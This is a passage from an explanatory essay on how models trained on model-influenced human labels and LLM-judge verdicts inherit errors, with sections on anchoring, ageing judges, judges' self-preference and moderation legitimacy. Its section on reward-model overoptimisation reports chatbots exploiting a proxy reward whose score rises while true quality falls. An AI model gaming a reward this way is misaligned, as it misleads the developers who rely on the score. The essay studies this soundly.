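so a is about 0.49. At that level, a training error of one point per round would leave the archive only about one point off.

The paper concludes that the suggestions anchored the experts, keeping their judgements close to what they saw first. But some experts may have recognised a good topic they wouldn't have thought of themselves, and comparing the two agreement rates can't separate that benefit from undue influence. Either way, the labels were no longer independent, which matters for the archive because later agreement between the experts and the model would be poor evidence that the model was right.

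*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found anchoring among crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) on a deliberately ambiguous task. It suggests that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence, and that specialists or people with ties to the community in question might behave differently. Crowdworkers can also consult a model without telling anyone, and those paid by the item have a financial reason to paste each item into a chatbot. If 30% of the labels came from chatbots in this way, the archive would have *a* = 0.3 even if the developer had shown no suggestions, and no column in it would show this.

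*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found much less influence in a large field experiment at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models on the university's past admissions decisions. Each model scored all 19,545 applications from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, by an average of about two points.

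Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result rules out effects larger than about one point, but one point would still be about a quarter of these applicants' chance, since only about 4% of them got in. The experiment didn't compare showing a score with showing none, so it can't show whether having a score at all changed how officers read applications.

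Still, these officers didn't copy the model. They were experienced, they read essays and recommendations, and the university presented the score as a rough guide for allocating attention, with no cut-off. The annotators in *The LLM Effect* saw a proposed answer that they could accept. This difference in what people saw may explain much of the difference in results, though neither study tested that.

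Lee and colleagues also describe research on which suggestions people overrule. In one study, child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the software displayed the wrong one. In another, people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. The first pattern would make a loop correct itself faster than the equation predicts, and the second would make it slower. An organisation can't safely use a value of *a* from somebody else's experiment, so it needs to measure its own.

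### Keeping human decisions identifiable

The council could start by recording who decided first. Suppose the model suggests refusing three tenants:

| Case | When the officer saw the suggestion | Officer's first decision | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Before deciding | None recorded | Refuse |
| 102 | After deciding | Approve | Refuse |
| 103 | Never | Approve | Approve |

An archive that kept only the last column would show two refusals and one approval, all by officers. The full record contains two independent decisions, both approvals. In case 102 the officer changed the decision after seeing the suggestion, perhaps because the model had detected something important. The council should be free to act on the final decision, but only the first decision shows what the officer thought without the model.

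Asking officers to decide before they see the suggestion takes more of their time, and they may hurry the first decision if they know that help is coming. Another option is to hide the suggestion completely in some cases, picked at random as for an audit sample. This also makes it possible to measure a. If the model suggests refusing 30% of tenants, and officers refuse 26% when they see its suggestions and 10% when they don't, then

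a = (26 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.8

Hiding some suggestions also weakens the loop. If officers follow 95% of the suggestions they see, but the council hides one in five, the effective value of a falls to 0.76. With a training error of one point, the recorded refusal rate then settles about 3 points too high instead of 19. If the next model trains only on the cases with hidden suggestions, the loop disappears, and the model is off by only the one point of training error.

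Hiding the rating from officers is not enough if the rating still determines how they handle the file. If the Home Office had concealed the colours but kept giving Red applications three times as long, refusals would still have reflected the difference in scrutiny. Cases with hidden ratings all need the same checks, whatever the rating.

Keeping model-influenced labels out of training is harder when nobody marked them at the time. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation system to avoid training on it later. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that can fit in a long translation. A verdict of "refuse" is too short to hold one, so the archive needs a separate column to record whether a model influenced the decision.

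Cases where officers overruled the model certainly record human decisions, but in a training set made up only of those cases, every label contradicts the model. If officers agreed with 900 correct suggestions and overruled 100 wrong ones, a successor trained on the 100 would learn nothing from the 900 cases its predecessor got right, and might learn to decide them the opposite way. Using only decisions from before the model arrived avoids this, but those records grow older every year and miss later rule changes.

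The council therefore needs a steady supply of new decisions that officers make without the model. That supply shrinks when an organisation cuts its review staff, as Meta is doing, and it is smallest for small groups. If 400 tenants apply each year and the council hides the model's suggestion from officers in one in five cases, it gets 80 independent decisions, about eight of them refusals. It could hide suggestions more often for tenants than for other applicants and correct for the difference when it trains the next model, but officers would then have to spend more time on the group that the old policy treated worst.

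## Models that judge their successors

Officers at the allotment council still sign every decision, even if many only confirm the model's suggestion. When AI developers train chatbots, one model often judges another's answers and nobody reviews the verdict. Preferences people expressed once can then influence several generations of models.

A hypothetical developer pays people in 2024 to compare 50,000 pairs of answers about gardening, trains a reward model on their choices, and uses its scores to train a chatbot. In 2025 that chatbot acts as an LLM judge and compares a million new pairs, and the developer trains a second reward model on its verdicts. The second reward model then scores the chatbot of 2026. The developer has collected no new human comparisons since 2024. If most of the people hired that year liked long answers, each later model could copy that preference or exaggerate it.

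### From human feedback to AI feedback

In 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, an early form of AI feedback. The company wrote a list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers in light of them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, which replaced human judgements of harmlessness, and on human comparisons of helpfulness.

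In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models. Their model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them itself and trained on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The improved model then repeated the process. Such a model can become a better judge as it becomes a better chatbot, but any bias toward its own style can also grow.

These methods are now common. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers adopted the verdicts of LLM judges for comparing models, reinforcement learning and filtering synthetic training data. One reason is the low price. The *JudgeLM* (2023) project spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or four cents each, and trained its own judge on them. AI feedback also makes norm drift easier to handle, because developers can have a model relabel a million pairs under a new principle instead of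 hiring new labellers.

However, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluation pipelines treat a judge's output as the truth or apply only rough corrections. Even the reference labels used to test judges may come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges this about its own test of code quality. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 cases and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so agreement with the labels is mostly agreement with another model.

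### Judges that go out of date

A judge trained on the answers of older models may struggle with those of newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this using questions with known answers, so they could check every verdict. The questions came from DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law.

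The researchers sorted nine models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On a single attempt, the weak models solved 17–26% of the maths problems and the strong ones 42–50%. Each pair of answers contained one correct and one wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the correct answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

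The researchers built their judges from three openly available models, whose names include their size in billions of weights. GPT-4o wrote explanations and verdicts for the training pairs, and the known answers showed which verdicts were right. The judges learned from this material in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the judge to imitate explanations that led to correct verdicts.
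- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** shows the judge a correct and an incorrect output for the same pair, and makes the correct one more likely relative to the other.
- **SFT+DPO** does both at once, with equal weight.

Two measures describe how well a judge ages:

FutureProof = (weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers) − (its accuracy on weak answers)

RefreshAdvantage = (strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers) − (weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers)

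The next table gives the results for maths problems that the judges hadn't trained on. "Weak → strong" means the judge trained on weak models' answers and then judged strong models' answers.

| Judge | Training | Weak → weak | Weak → strong | Strong → strong | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | −5.5 | +7.0 |
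| | SFT+DPO | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | −1.6 | +4.3 |
| | SFT+DPO | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | −3.5 | +7.6 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| | SFT+DPO | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | −6.2 | +5.9 |

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning:

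| Judge | Training | Weak → weak | Weak → strong | Strong → strong | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 33.7% | 33.6% | 34.9% | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| | DPO | 44.5% | 43.6% | 45.8% | −1.0 | +2.3 |
| | SFT+DPO | 45.0% | 44.0% | 47.1% | −1.1 | +3.2 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 43.8% | 42.0% | 44.0% | −1.8 | +2.0 |
| | DPO | 53.6% | 52.9% | 55.8% | −0.7 | +3.0 |
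| | SFT+DPO | 53.9% | 52.9% | 57.3% | −1.0 | +4.4 |

FutureProof is negative in all 15 rows, but that alone doesn't prove that the judges had aged. Before any judge training, the same three base models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the strong models' maths answers, so those answers may simply be harder to judge. RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers. It is positive in every row and averages about 4 points on maths and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro. (The paper's discussion credits the gain of 7.6 points to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its accuracy figures give that judge 4.4.)

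Training a new judge from scratch takes more resources than updating an old one. Singh and colleagues therefore took the weak-trained DPO judges and trained them further on strong models' answers to the maths problems. The table shows the judges' accuracy on strong answers.

| Judge | Weak only | Weak, then strong | Strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
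| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The paper describes a fresh judge's remaining advantage as close to zero for the two higher-scoring models, but these figures put it at 3.7 to 4.3 points for all three. The update made one pass through the data, compared with three in the original training, so a longer update might have helped more.

Replacing a weak-trained judge with a strong-trained one did little harm to accuracy on weak models' answers. The strong-trained Mistral-24B with DPO scored 66.3% on these answers, about 2 points below the weak-trained version, and the equivalent Ministral-8B judge scored slightly higher than its weak-trained version. New questions reduced accuracy more than new models did. The weak-trained Mistral-24B judge was 76.6% accurate on new answers to problems from its training set but 68.6% accurate on unseen problems.

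All of this is case drift, since the correct answer to a maths problem doesn't change. A judge of chatbot manners would also face norm drift. The models are small and old by now, but a developer who reuses last year's judge is in the same position. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges.

Updating the judge can make old and new marks hard to compare. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that absolute marks are likely to shift when the judge changes, so a chatbot that got 7 out of 10 from the old judge may not be worse than one that gets 8 from the new one. The developer would have to mark the old chatbot again with the new judge to compare the two. Human panels are harder to reuse. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess AI answers to executives' decision tasks, notes that extending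 the comparison to newer models becomes infeasible as the organisers lose access to those experts.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Even an up-to-date reward model can mislead if developers optimise too hard for its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true quality of answers changes as optimisation increases. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot's answers for a small model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

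They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. Reinforcement learning instead changes the chatbot's weights. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original chatbot, using a standard measure called KL divergence. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

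Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain over the original chatbot. α describes how quickly answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement fades. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to work out an example. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
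| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is then hardly better than choosing from four. But the small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. The peak comes at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

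Increasing optimisation causes two problems. High scores are partly luck, so choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for answers the reward model overrates. This makes the true gain smaller than the predicted gain, but in the simplest cases it wouldn't make answers worse. The decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the archive, such as the 2,000-word reply about compost.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, which many developers use, had about the same effect as stopping early. Collecting fresh labels should help more. If developers split reinforcement learning into k stages and train a new reward model at each, the curve predicts an extra gain of β × d × ln k. This prediction assumes α and β stay the same at every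 stage, and the researchers didn't test it.

The gold model is also only a partial substitute for people. If labellers choose answers that only look helpful, the curves miss the additional harm because the gold model's verdicts count as the truth in this experiment.

Some methods, such as DPO, train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

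Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on the KL divergence that developers allow, K. It grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a much larger gold model. It implies that developers should let the chatbot move further from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of their data grows. Under the formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

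### Judges that favour their relatives

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that LLM judges could recognise their own writing and preferred it. Using a different model as the judge may not avoid this self-preference, because chatbots are often trained on other models' answers, possibly including the judge's.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, so each large model had its own students. The large models then judged the students against each other.

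The score compares two judges. If judge A gives its own student a 60% win rate and judge B gives the same student 40%, A's figure is 20% above the average of the two figures. The score is the average of this excess for the two judges, each measured on its own student. For GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6% with one kind of student and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. That could mean that neither judge favoured its student, but the score would also be zero if both judges had the same preferences and overrated the same student.

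The closeness of the relationship mattered, as the scores for GPT and Gemini judges show:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so asking them to do so wouldn't reveal the bias. Yet a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the judges were apparently responding to familiar tone and layout. The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and stronger on writing and programming.

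It was also much weaker, at 5.2%, when the large models only chose between existing answers and the students were trained on those choices with DPO. That is closer to what a judge does when it labels data for its successor. Still, if a developer uses the same model to write the training answers, label preferences and grade the finished chatbot, the bias can enter at several points.

Known biases can be hard to remove. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 made mistakes in favour of models related to it than against them. Changing the judge's instructions left this gap at about 18 points, while a correction estimated from a held-out set reduced it to 7. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length made a judge worse at finding the best summaries in one collection, because people had given the longer ones higher marks.

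Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. Goel and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, allowing for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, so high agreement between good models proves little. For two-way choices, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

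If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5.

Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

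Shared mistakes weaken panels of AI judges. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all err on the same cases, it is wrong 10% of the time, and their unanimity makes the wrong verdicts look certain. Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

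A developer who spots a bad habit in an old model might filter traces of that habit out of the labels the model produces. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. In the 2025 experiments, this happened when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones, and generally not otherwise. This is probably because a small weight change that affects how one model responds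 to both numbers and cats has different effects in a model with different weights.

Successive models from one developer may well share a base model, so the finding matters for judges that label data for their successors. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

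How often a student mentioned its teacher's preferred animal also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. Before training, a student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 8.9% of answers. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched the ones used in training, and in 12.9% when the researchers left the instructions out.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public, so these results may not explain every case. A one-word verdict also carries much less information than a long list of numbers. The risk is probably greater when a judge writes explanations and its successor trains on them.

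### Why the judge saves at most half the labels

Developers can correct for a judge's bias by having people check some of its verdicts. Suppose a judge approves 80% of a chatbot's 100,000 answers. Experts then grade a random 500 of the 100,000 and approve 71%, whereas the judge approved 78% of the same 500. The judge's approval rate is therefore about 7 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 7 = 73%.

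This should need fewer expert labels than ignoring the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' verdicts. With unlimited judge verdicts, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Each expert label is then worth at most two, so the judge saves no more than half of them.

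For example, suppose a chatbot gives 90 right and 10 wrong answers to 100 questions, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. If the judge catches five of the wrong answers, it misses the other five and must also reject five right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Then ρ² is about 0.20, and the judge saves only about 20% of the expert labels. A judge that caught all ten wrong answers but also rejected ten right ones would save 44%, even though half of its rejections would still be false alarms. When a chatbot makes few mistakes, even a fairly accurate judge can make as many mistakes as the chatbot does.

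High agreement with experts doesn't solve this, since even a judge that approved everything would agree with them on 90 of the 100 answers.

Without correction, scoring chatbots by how often they agree with a weaker judge can even rank a worse chatbot above a better one. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and two chatbots get all of those right and some of the others. The first chatbot is right on 85% of all questions and agrees with the judge on 95%. The second is right on 95% but agrees with the judge on 85%, because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong.

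Dorner and colleagues checked their limit against real results on general-knowledge questions and on chatbot answers that experts had compared. With a model judge's help, each expert label was worth more than two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often worth far less. The limit assumes simple random sampling and a judging task about as hard as the original task. It rises as the judge improves, so if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, each expert label could be worth up to four.

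### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, which is the best reply to these objections. Finding the factors of a large number may take months, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the result. A program can run code against tests or check a formal proof line by line. In such cases, a weak judge can reliably assess a much stronger model, and developers may not need a trained judge at all. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also avoids much of the trouble with ageing, family resemblance and flattering style, because the result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. The check still has to cover what matters, since code can pass every test and fail on an untested case.

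Some parts of moderation and legal work can be checked this way. A program can check whether a post links to a banned website, whether an appeal arrived before the deadline, or whether the interest on an arbitration award was calculated correctly. It can also confirm that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words.

For other questions, only part of the answer is easier to check than to produce. A judge can compare each statement in a draft award with the page it cites, which takes less work than writing the award. But to find out whether the draft omits an important letter, the judge has to read the whole file and understand the dispute, which is most of the original task.

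Many questions can be checked only against human judgement. Whether the compost post is a joke or a threat depends on how forum members understand it. A court may have to decide whether a builder's delay was reasonable, a witness is believable or a penalty is proportionate. A stronger model might reason about these questions better than its predecessor, but its developer can't show this by testing it against the predecessor's verdicts. Someone has to collect new decisions from people who know the forum or the law, and within Dorner's limit, a model judge can make 500 of those decisions as informative as 1,000 at most.

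## When people have reason to accept the decisions

If the gardening forum's classifier agrees with the moderators 97% of the time and removes a member's post, the member can still object that no moderator looked at it. When a moderator removed a post, its author had reasons to accept the decision even while thinking it wrong. The members had chosen the moderator, who could say which rule the post broke, hear the author's side and pass the case to a colleague. The author had also accepted these arrangements on joining. Training a model to copy the moderators' verdicts doesn't ensure that any of these reasons still holds when the model decides.

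### Good results and fair procedures

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, describes legitimacy as what public decision-making needs to exercise authority over people rightfully. Pure instrumentalists think good results are enough, while pure proceduralists think the procedure needs virtues of its own, such as letting the people affected understand it and contribute to it. An instrumentalist could say that a model that reaches the same verdicts as the moderators is as legitimate as they are, but a proceduralist would also need to know about the procedure. Danaher prefers a mixture, because pure instrumentalism might excuse a court that mistreats witnesses to get accurate evidence, and pure proceduralism might excuse a respectful process that leads to bad decisions.

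An algocracy, in Danaher's sense, is a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Danaher's worry about it adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by those outcomes.
2. Some people are better than others at identifying the good outcomes.
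3. Giving those people the power to decide makes the decisions more likely to be legitimate.
4. So power should go to the experts.

If algorithms are better than people at finding good outcomes, the same argument supports giving them power, even when nobody can understand them. Danaher thinks it would be wrong to give up the benefits of such systems, but he also doubts that people can keep a meaningful role in them.

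The second step needs more support when the algorithm has learned from an archive of past decisions. The algorithm's agreement with reviewers can't show that it finds better outcomes than they do. Showing that requires an independent standard, such as Goldberg's diagnoses, and the forum has no such standard for judging a joke.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of duties that rulers owe the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. This is a fair criticism of arguments that treat a model as a new kind of official. It is a much weaker defence of the organisation using the model, because a council that owed applicants an explanation before it bought a model presumably still owes them one afterwards.

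### Who has the power to decide

A model doesn't acquire an officer's authority by predicting what the officer would do, just as a court clerk who could predict a judge's sentences with 97% accuracy would still have no power to send anyone to prison. An organisation can grant the model authority separately. The forum's members could vote to let the classifier delete posts, and a legislature could let a model issue permits, but they would have to know what they were authorising.

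Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, showed how easily power can pass to people who were never given it. Citron studied automated American systems that decided on welfare benefits and other matters, and found that programmers routinely changed the rules while translating them into code. Colorado's benefits system imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in violation of the law, and it asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. The programmers had in effect made new policy, without delegated authority or the public consultation that American agencies normally need for a new rule.

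Engineers who train a model make similar choices, such as which years of decisions to use and what score leads to removal. Suppose the forum gets 200 joking threats a month, all with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would remove all of them, and a threshold of 0.9 would remove none. The members might care more about that choice than most of their written rules, yet an engineer could make it in an afternoon. *Man and machine* likewise treats the score at which a defendant counts as high-risk as a question of values that data can't settle.

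Citron's remedies include publishing a system's source code and testing the system on hypothetical cases designed by independent policy experts. Agencies would run these tests before launch, during use and whenever the policy changed. Source code reveals little about a trained model, whose behaviour depends on its weights. The tests suit trained models well, though, and could include cases where the current rule requires a different outcome from the archived decisions.

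### Reasons and a hearing

A moderator can tell the person who wrote the compost post that rule 4 forbids joking threats. The classifier can output a score of 0.93 and list the words that raised it, but those words, "butt" and "heap", break no rule. Danaher distinguishes systems that people can explain in ordinary language from systems that rely on factors too complex to explain that way. Keeping a person in charge of the second kind may achieve little, since that person will have difficulty questioning the result.

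Citron wants every automated system to keep an audit trail that records the facts and the rule behind each small step of a decision, and who entered the facts. An agency could then tell people why they lost. A language model can write a plausible reason for each decision, but that reason may not be the one that produced the verdict. The procedure that Chen and Zhang tested comes closer to an audit trail because it derives the verdict from past cases that a reader can look up.

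A hearing lets the person affected supply what the record lacks. The person who wrote the compost post could point to years of mutual teasing, and the target could point to the request to stop. For this reason, Citron thinks people should keep applying the rules that allow for unforeseen circumstances. But a hearing is useless if the person in charge assumes that the computer is right, which is called automation bias. Citron proposes training hearing officers about this bias, citing evidence that trained people examine a system's suggestions more closely. She would also require officers to explain in detail any reliance on the computer's findings.

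Money is another obstacle. Under the test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Suppose a child loses health benefits worth $3,000 and an expert would charge $60,000 to find the fault in the software. That expense seems hard to justify for one child, but if the same fault has affected 4,000 people, it comes to $15 each. Citron argues that courts should count the benefit of correcting the fault in future cases. The argument also applies to a trained model, whose mistakes recur in every similar case.

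### Appeal and consent

People may accept a doubtful decision because someone else can correct it. That safeguard disappears if the appeal goes back to the same model with the same text, because the model will give the same answer. A different model trained on the same archive is only slightly better, since it has probably learned the same errors. An appeal needs new information or a judge who makes different mistakes.

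Of the reasons to accept a human adjudicator's decisions, consent carries over most easily to an automated one when people have a real choice. Parties to an arbitration can choose a human arbitrator instead of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, and a human signs the award either way. Someone who wants to visit a daughter in Toronto has to deal with Canada's immigration department, however it sorts applications. Members of the gardening forum are somewhere in between. They could leave, but their friends and ten years of advice are on the forum. They agreed to have moderators apply the rules, but treating that as agreement to a model trained on the moderators' verdicts would be a stretch.

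### Mercy and consistency

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish equitable justice, in which a judge uses moral discretion, from codified justice, which favours standard treatment. They expect AI to shift courts towards codified justice. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they argue that codified justice is cheaper and that firms will promise more of it. People's values may then change to suit what AI does well. Re and Solow-Niederman fear that law will become harder to understand and too dependent on data, and that people will feel alienated and disillusioned with it.

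Training on an archive of discretionary decisions complicates this distinction. If judges showed mercy in many past cases, the model can learn when they tended to do so. But it then applies that pattern as a standard, which doesn't help a defendant whose reason for mercy is new.

Re and Solow-Niederman suggest that courts could experiment without committing themselves, developers could try to build equity into the software, or people and machines could divide the work. Governments could help to shape the market, possibly by supporting public alternatives to private systems, which they consider the most promising approach. Jotwell illustrates the division of labour with football, where video evidence generally settles whether a goal was scored but is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off, which also raise questions of fairness.

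The best defence of automation is that human justice is often far from the ideal. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another judge there granted it to 88%. An applicant assigned to the first judge gets an authorised decider, a hearing and reasons, but still has cause to feel cheated. A model would at least treat identical files the same way.

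A model trained on both judges' decisions might remove the differences between them by refusing everyone. If the two judges decided equal numbers of similar claims, they granted about 46.5% overall, so a model that couldn't tell the claims apart would reject them all at a threshold of 50%. Nearly half the applicants would then be denied asylum that the judges would have granted. Someone with authority has to decide which judge was closer to the law before anyone trains a model on such an archive.

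Defenders can also say that a model's standards are easier to inspect, because an investigator can rerun a case with one fact changed. But only people with access to the model can do this. *Man and machine* reports that the company behind COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, provides limited documentation of how the score works, and that researchers have had to try to reconstruct its method.

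Keeping a judge in charge also limits how much a model can improve consistency. *Man and machine* finds that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. A court that wants both an authorised human decider and identical treatment of identical cases will have to trade some of one for more of the other.

### What people say they would accept

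Whether people accept automated decisions is a separate question from whether they should, but it matters to any organisation that depends on cooperation. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to each rate a human decider and an automated one for one of four kinds of decision. The table shows the share who found each decider at least somewhat acceptable.

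| Decision | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

People significantly preferred a human decision-maker in every case except insurance. They valued compassion and the ability to consider more than the numbers, for instance when a young adult or an immigrant has little credit history. But they also worried about human prejudice, moods and pressure to meet quotas, and many thought automated systems were faster and more objective.

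In the scenario for human sentencing, a company determines the length of the sentence. Participants may have rated it low because they thought a company had no right to make that decision. If so, the rating shows little about how people view sentencing by judges.

Participants also chose between accuracy and equal treatment, and 68% to 80% preferred the more accurate options even though these favoured one group. But the survey's example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes. People might choose differently if the system favoured their own race or another one, so the result is poor evidence that the public would tolerate discrimination.

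Better procedures can make an automated decider more acceptable. In experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, 2022), people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but a hearing and an understandable decision made up for part of the difference. This suggests that people object to AI judges partly because they feel unheard and uninformed, and an organisation can address both problems. Like Bosri and colleagues, these researchers used imagined cases, and people who have just lost a real case may feel differently.

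*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) asked 863 registered users whether ten real comments from AOL's website, including threats, hate speech and personal attacks, should stay up. Their choices matched the AI's initial decision 65% of the time and the professional moderators' final decision 54% of the time. This difference alone does not show that users would rather have the AI in charge.

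Much of the difference in agreement is due to leniency. Users would have published 66% of the comments, the AI 70% and the professionals 50%. At those rates, users would agree by chance with the AI about 56% of the time and with the professionals 50% of the time, which accounts for roughly six of the ten points between them. The AI's mistakes also mattered less, because a professional checked everything it published. And ten comments are too few to represent a website.

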